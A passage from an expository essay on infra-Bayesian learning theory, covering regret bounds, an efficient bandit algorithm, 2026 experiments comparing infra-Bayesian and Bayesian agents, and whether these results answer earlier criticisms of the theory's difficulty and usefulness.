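The bound can be large. In Kosoy's example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines every month, Z is 10, W is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12, so the bound is about 4,600 × √N. If the best and worst monthly results differ by 1, the doctor can't lose more than N in N months anyway, so the bound adds no information until N is about 21 million. Appel and Kosoy later replaced Z² with Z, which makes the bound about ten times smaller here and lowers that threshold to about 210,000 months, still far longer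 than any patient lives. A learner might do much better than its bound, but these theorems are mainly evidence that learning is possible rather than that it is fast.

Appel and Kosoy also gave a general test of whether a class of hypotheses is learnable, and applied their method to reinforcement learning in episodes. With H steps per episode, S states (not the S in the previous formula), A actions and T episodes, their bound grows as H × √(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and adjust for the two papers' different reward scales, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is about 156,000 episodes with 5 states and 2 actions. Appel and Kosoy did not provide a computationally efficient algorithm.

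In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm for a special case of the bandit problem, in which the options and the outcomes each form a ball. Their first version plays each option for a fixed number of rounds, n, and then checks whether the average outcome fits what it has learned so far. The average rarely fails to fit, and the total regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n. Over a million rounds, the best choice of n is about 10,000, for a regret of about 20,000. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound so that it grows as √T, or about 1,000 after a million rounds if constants and logarithms are left out. The improved algorithm abandons an option as soon as it has enough evidence against its current beliefs.

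Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finite lists are very common in practice, and the doctor's example has one because each of three symptoms is either present or absent.

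### The experiments of 2026

The program by Aryal and colleagues provides the first experimental results. Its infra-Bayesian agent made the best choice in Newcomb's problem at every level of predictor accuracy they tried. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box earns 10a on average and taking both earns 11 − 10a, so the agent should switch to one box when a passes 0.55, and it did. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't test Kosoy's claim about learning.

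A second experiment did involve learning. One slot machine pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the safe and risky worlds. The table compares it with Bayesian agents, which start with a probability that the world is risky and always choose the option with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

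| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a badly mistaken Bayesian, no better than an accurate one in risky worlds, and much worse than an accurate one in safe worlds. Each pull of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls, in which case the agent almost never used the better machine.

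The figures also imply that each pull of the trapped machine had about a 1% chance of a catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian who knew which machine paid out more often would avoid the trapped machine if it gave the world more than a 4% chance of being risky. The Bayesian agent that failed had started at 1%. The experiment therefore shows that caution helps when a prior is badly wrong, but a moderately cautious prior would have helped about as much.

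Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theory's own standard is more lenient, because it compares the agent's reward only with what the agent could have guaranteed without knowing whether the world was safe.

### Whether the new results answer the complaint

| Problem | Matolcsi's view in 2023 | Results from 2025 and 2026 |
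|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis matches the world exactly | Improved, but unclear by how much | Regret bounds for bandits and episodic learning |
| Learning takes too much data or computation | Not addressed | An efficient algorithm for one special case |
| Irreversible traps | Not addressed | No progress, since the agent can always try again |
| Newcomb-like problems | Handled well | Tests in games whose rules the agent already knew |
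| Games between similar agents | Only preliminary results | No general solution |
| No negative values in physicalism | A fatal flaw | Not addressed |

The theory now has results for bandits and episodic learning, so the complaint that it consisted mostly of definitions and conjectures is out of date, at least in those areas. These results concern the problem that Kosoy and Appel developed the theory to solve. But a reader who cares most about traps or physicalism has little more reason to learn it than in 2023.

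If many people had stayed away because there were too few theorems, interest should have risen once the theorems appeared. There is no sign of this on the forum. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists 62 comments on the 2020 introduction. Kosoy's list of posts shows 4 comments and 77 points for the April 2025 announcement of the paper with Appel, and 2 comments and 30 points for another paper announced that June. A call that February for people interested in a mentorship program drew 5 comments and 54 points. However, short posts linking to technical papers rarely start long discussions, and specialists may have read the papers without visiting the forum.

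Fifteen people worked on the 2026 experiments, which is a clearer sign of interest. But they cite neither of the 2025 papers with regret bounds, so the new theorems probably didn't attract them.

### Telling difficulty from choice

The claim that a text is hard is separate from the claim that readers chose not to make the effort, and both can be true. Readers may take on a hard text if they expect a great deal from it, and may ignore an easy one if they expect nothing. Someone who reports giving up could be describing the difficulty or their own low expectations, since readers need to expect more from a harder text to keep going.

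An experiment could help show whether readers stopped because the posts were hard or because they doubted the payoff. Researchers could recruit people with similar mathematical training and pay some of them to finish the first three technical posts, whatever they thought of the theory, then ask them to work out an update for a new version of the coin example. If most succeeded in about the time they needed for other mathematics of similar length, the posts would not be unusually hard, and people who gave up probably had other reasons. If most failed, doubts about the payoff could not be the main explanation.

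The researchers could measure the effect of those doubts by giving the same posts to unpaid readers and showing half of them a one-page summary of the proved results first. If many more of that half kept reading, then readers' expectations about results affect whether they continue, even if the posts are also hard.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. As a fellow, Matolcsi was close to being a paid reader. His doubts about the theory's usefulness may explain why he planned to look into other approaches, but they poorly explain why he still hadn't understood parts of it by then.
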